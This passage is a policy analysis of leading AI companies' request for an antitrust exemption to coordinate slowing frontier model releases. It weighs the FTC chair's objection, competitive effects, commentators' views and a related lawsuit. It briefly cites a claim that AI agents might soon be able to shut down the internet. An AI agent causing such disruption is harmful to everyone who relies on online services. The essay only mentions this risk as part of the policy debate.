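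The administration's response was mostly hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He saw this as a request for barriers against new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and that the president would set policy, but the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes much the same view to the administration. Another senior American official was more cautious, saying that enforcers needed to hear more before they judged joint work on safety (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

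Ferguson was right to focus on the combination of an exemption and a law that slows everyone else. If the leading closed developers agreed to pause for three months and nobody else did, developers of open-weight models, who are about three months behind, could catch up, unless they depend on copying the leaders' output. With only an exemption, the leaders might therefore lose their advantage. If a law also made everyone else slow down, the leaders would keep their positions and face less pressure to cut prices. That benefit doesn't make the request insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

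The case for an exemption depends on how dangerous the next models are. Amodei said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. If that is roughly correct, a few months of weaker competition would be a small harm by comparison. Antitrust officials are poorly placed to judge such a claim, and the companies that know the most about it also have the most to gain from an exemption.

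Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, finds that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies still face some legal risk without an exemption. Within days of Ferguson's remarks, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown to the detriment of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

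If Congress does grant an exemption, it could limit the damage by restricting the exemption to agreements on safety tests and the timing of new models, and by having a government official attend the talks. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, customers or access to computing. Otherwise, developers that agreed to delay their next models could also agree on which startups to supply in the meantime.
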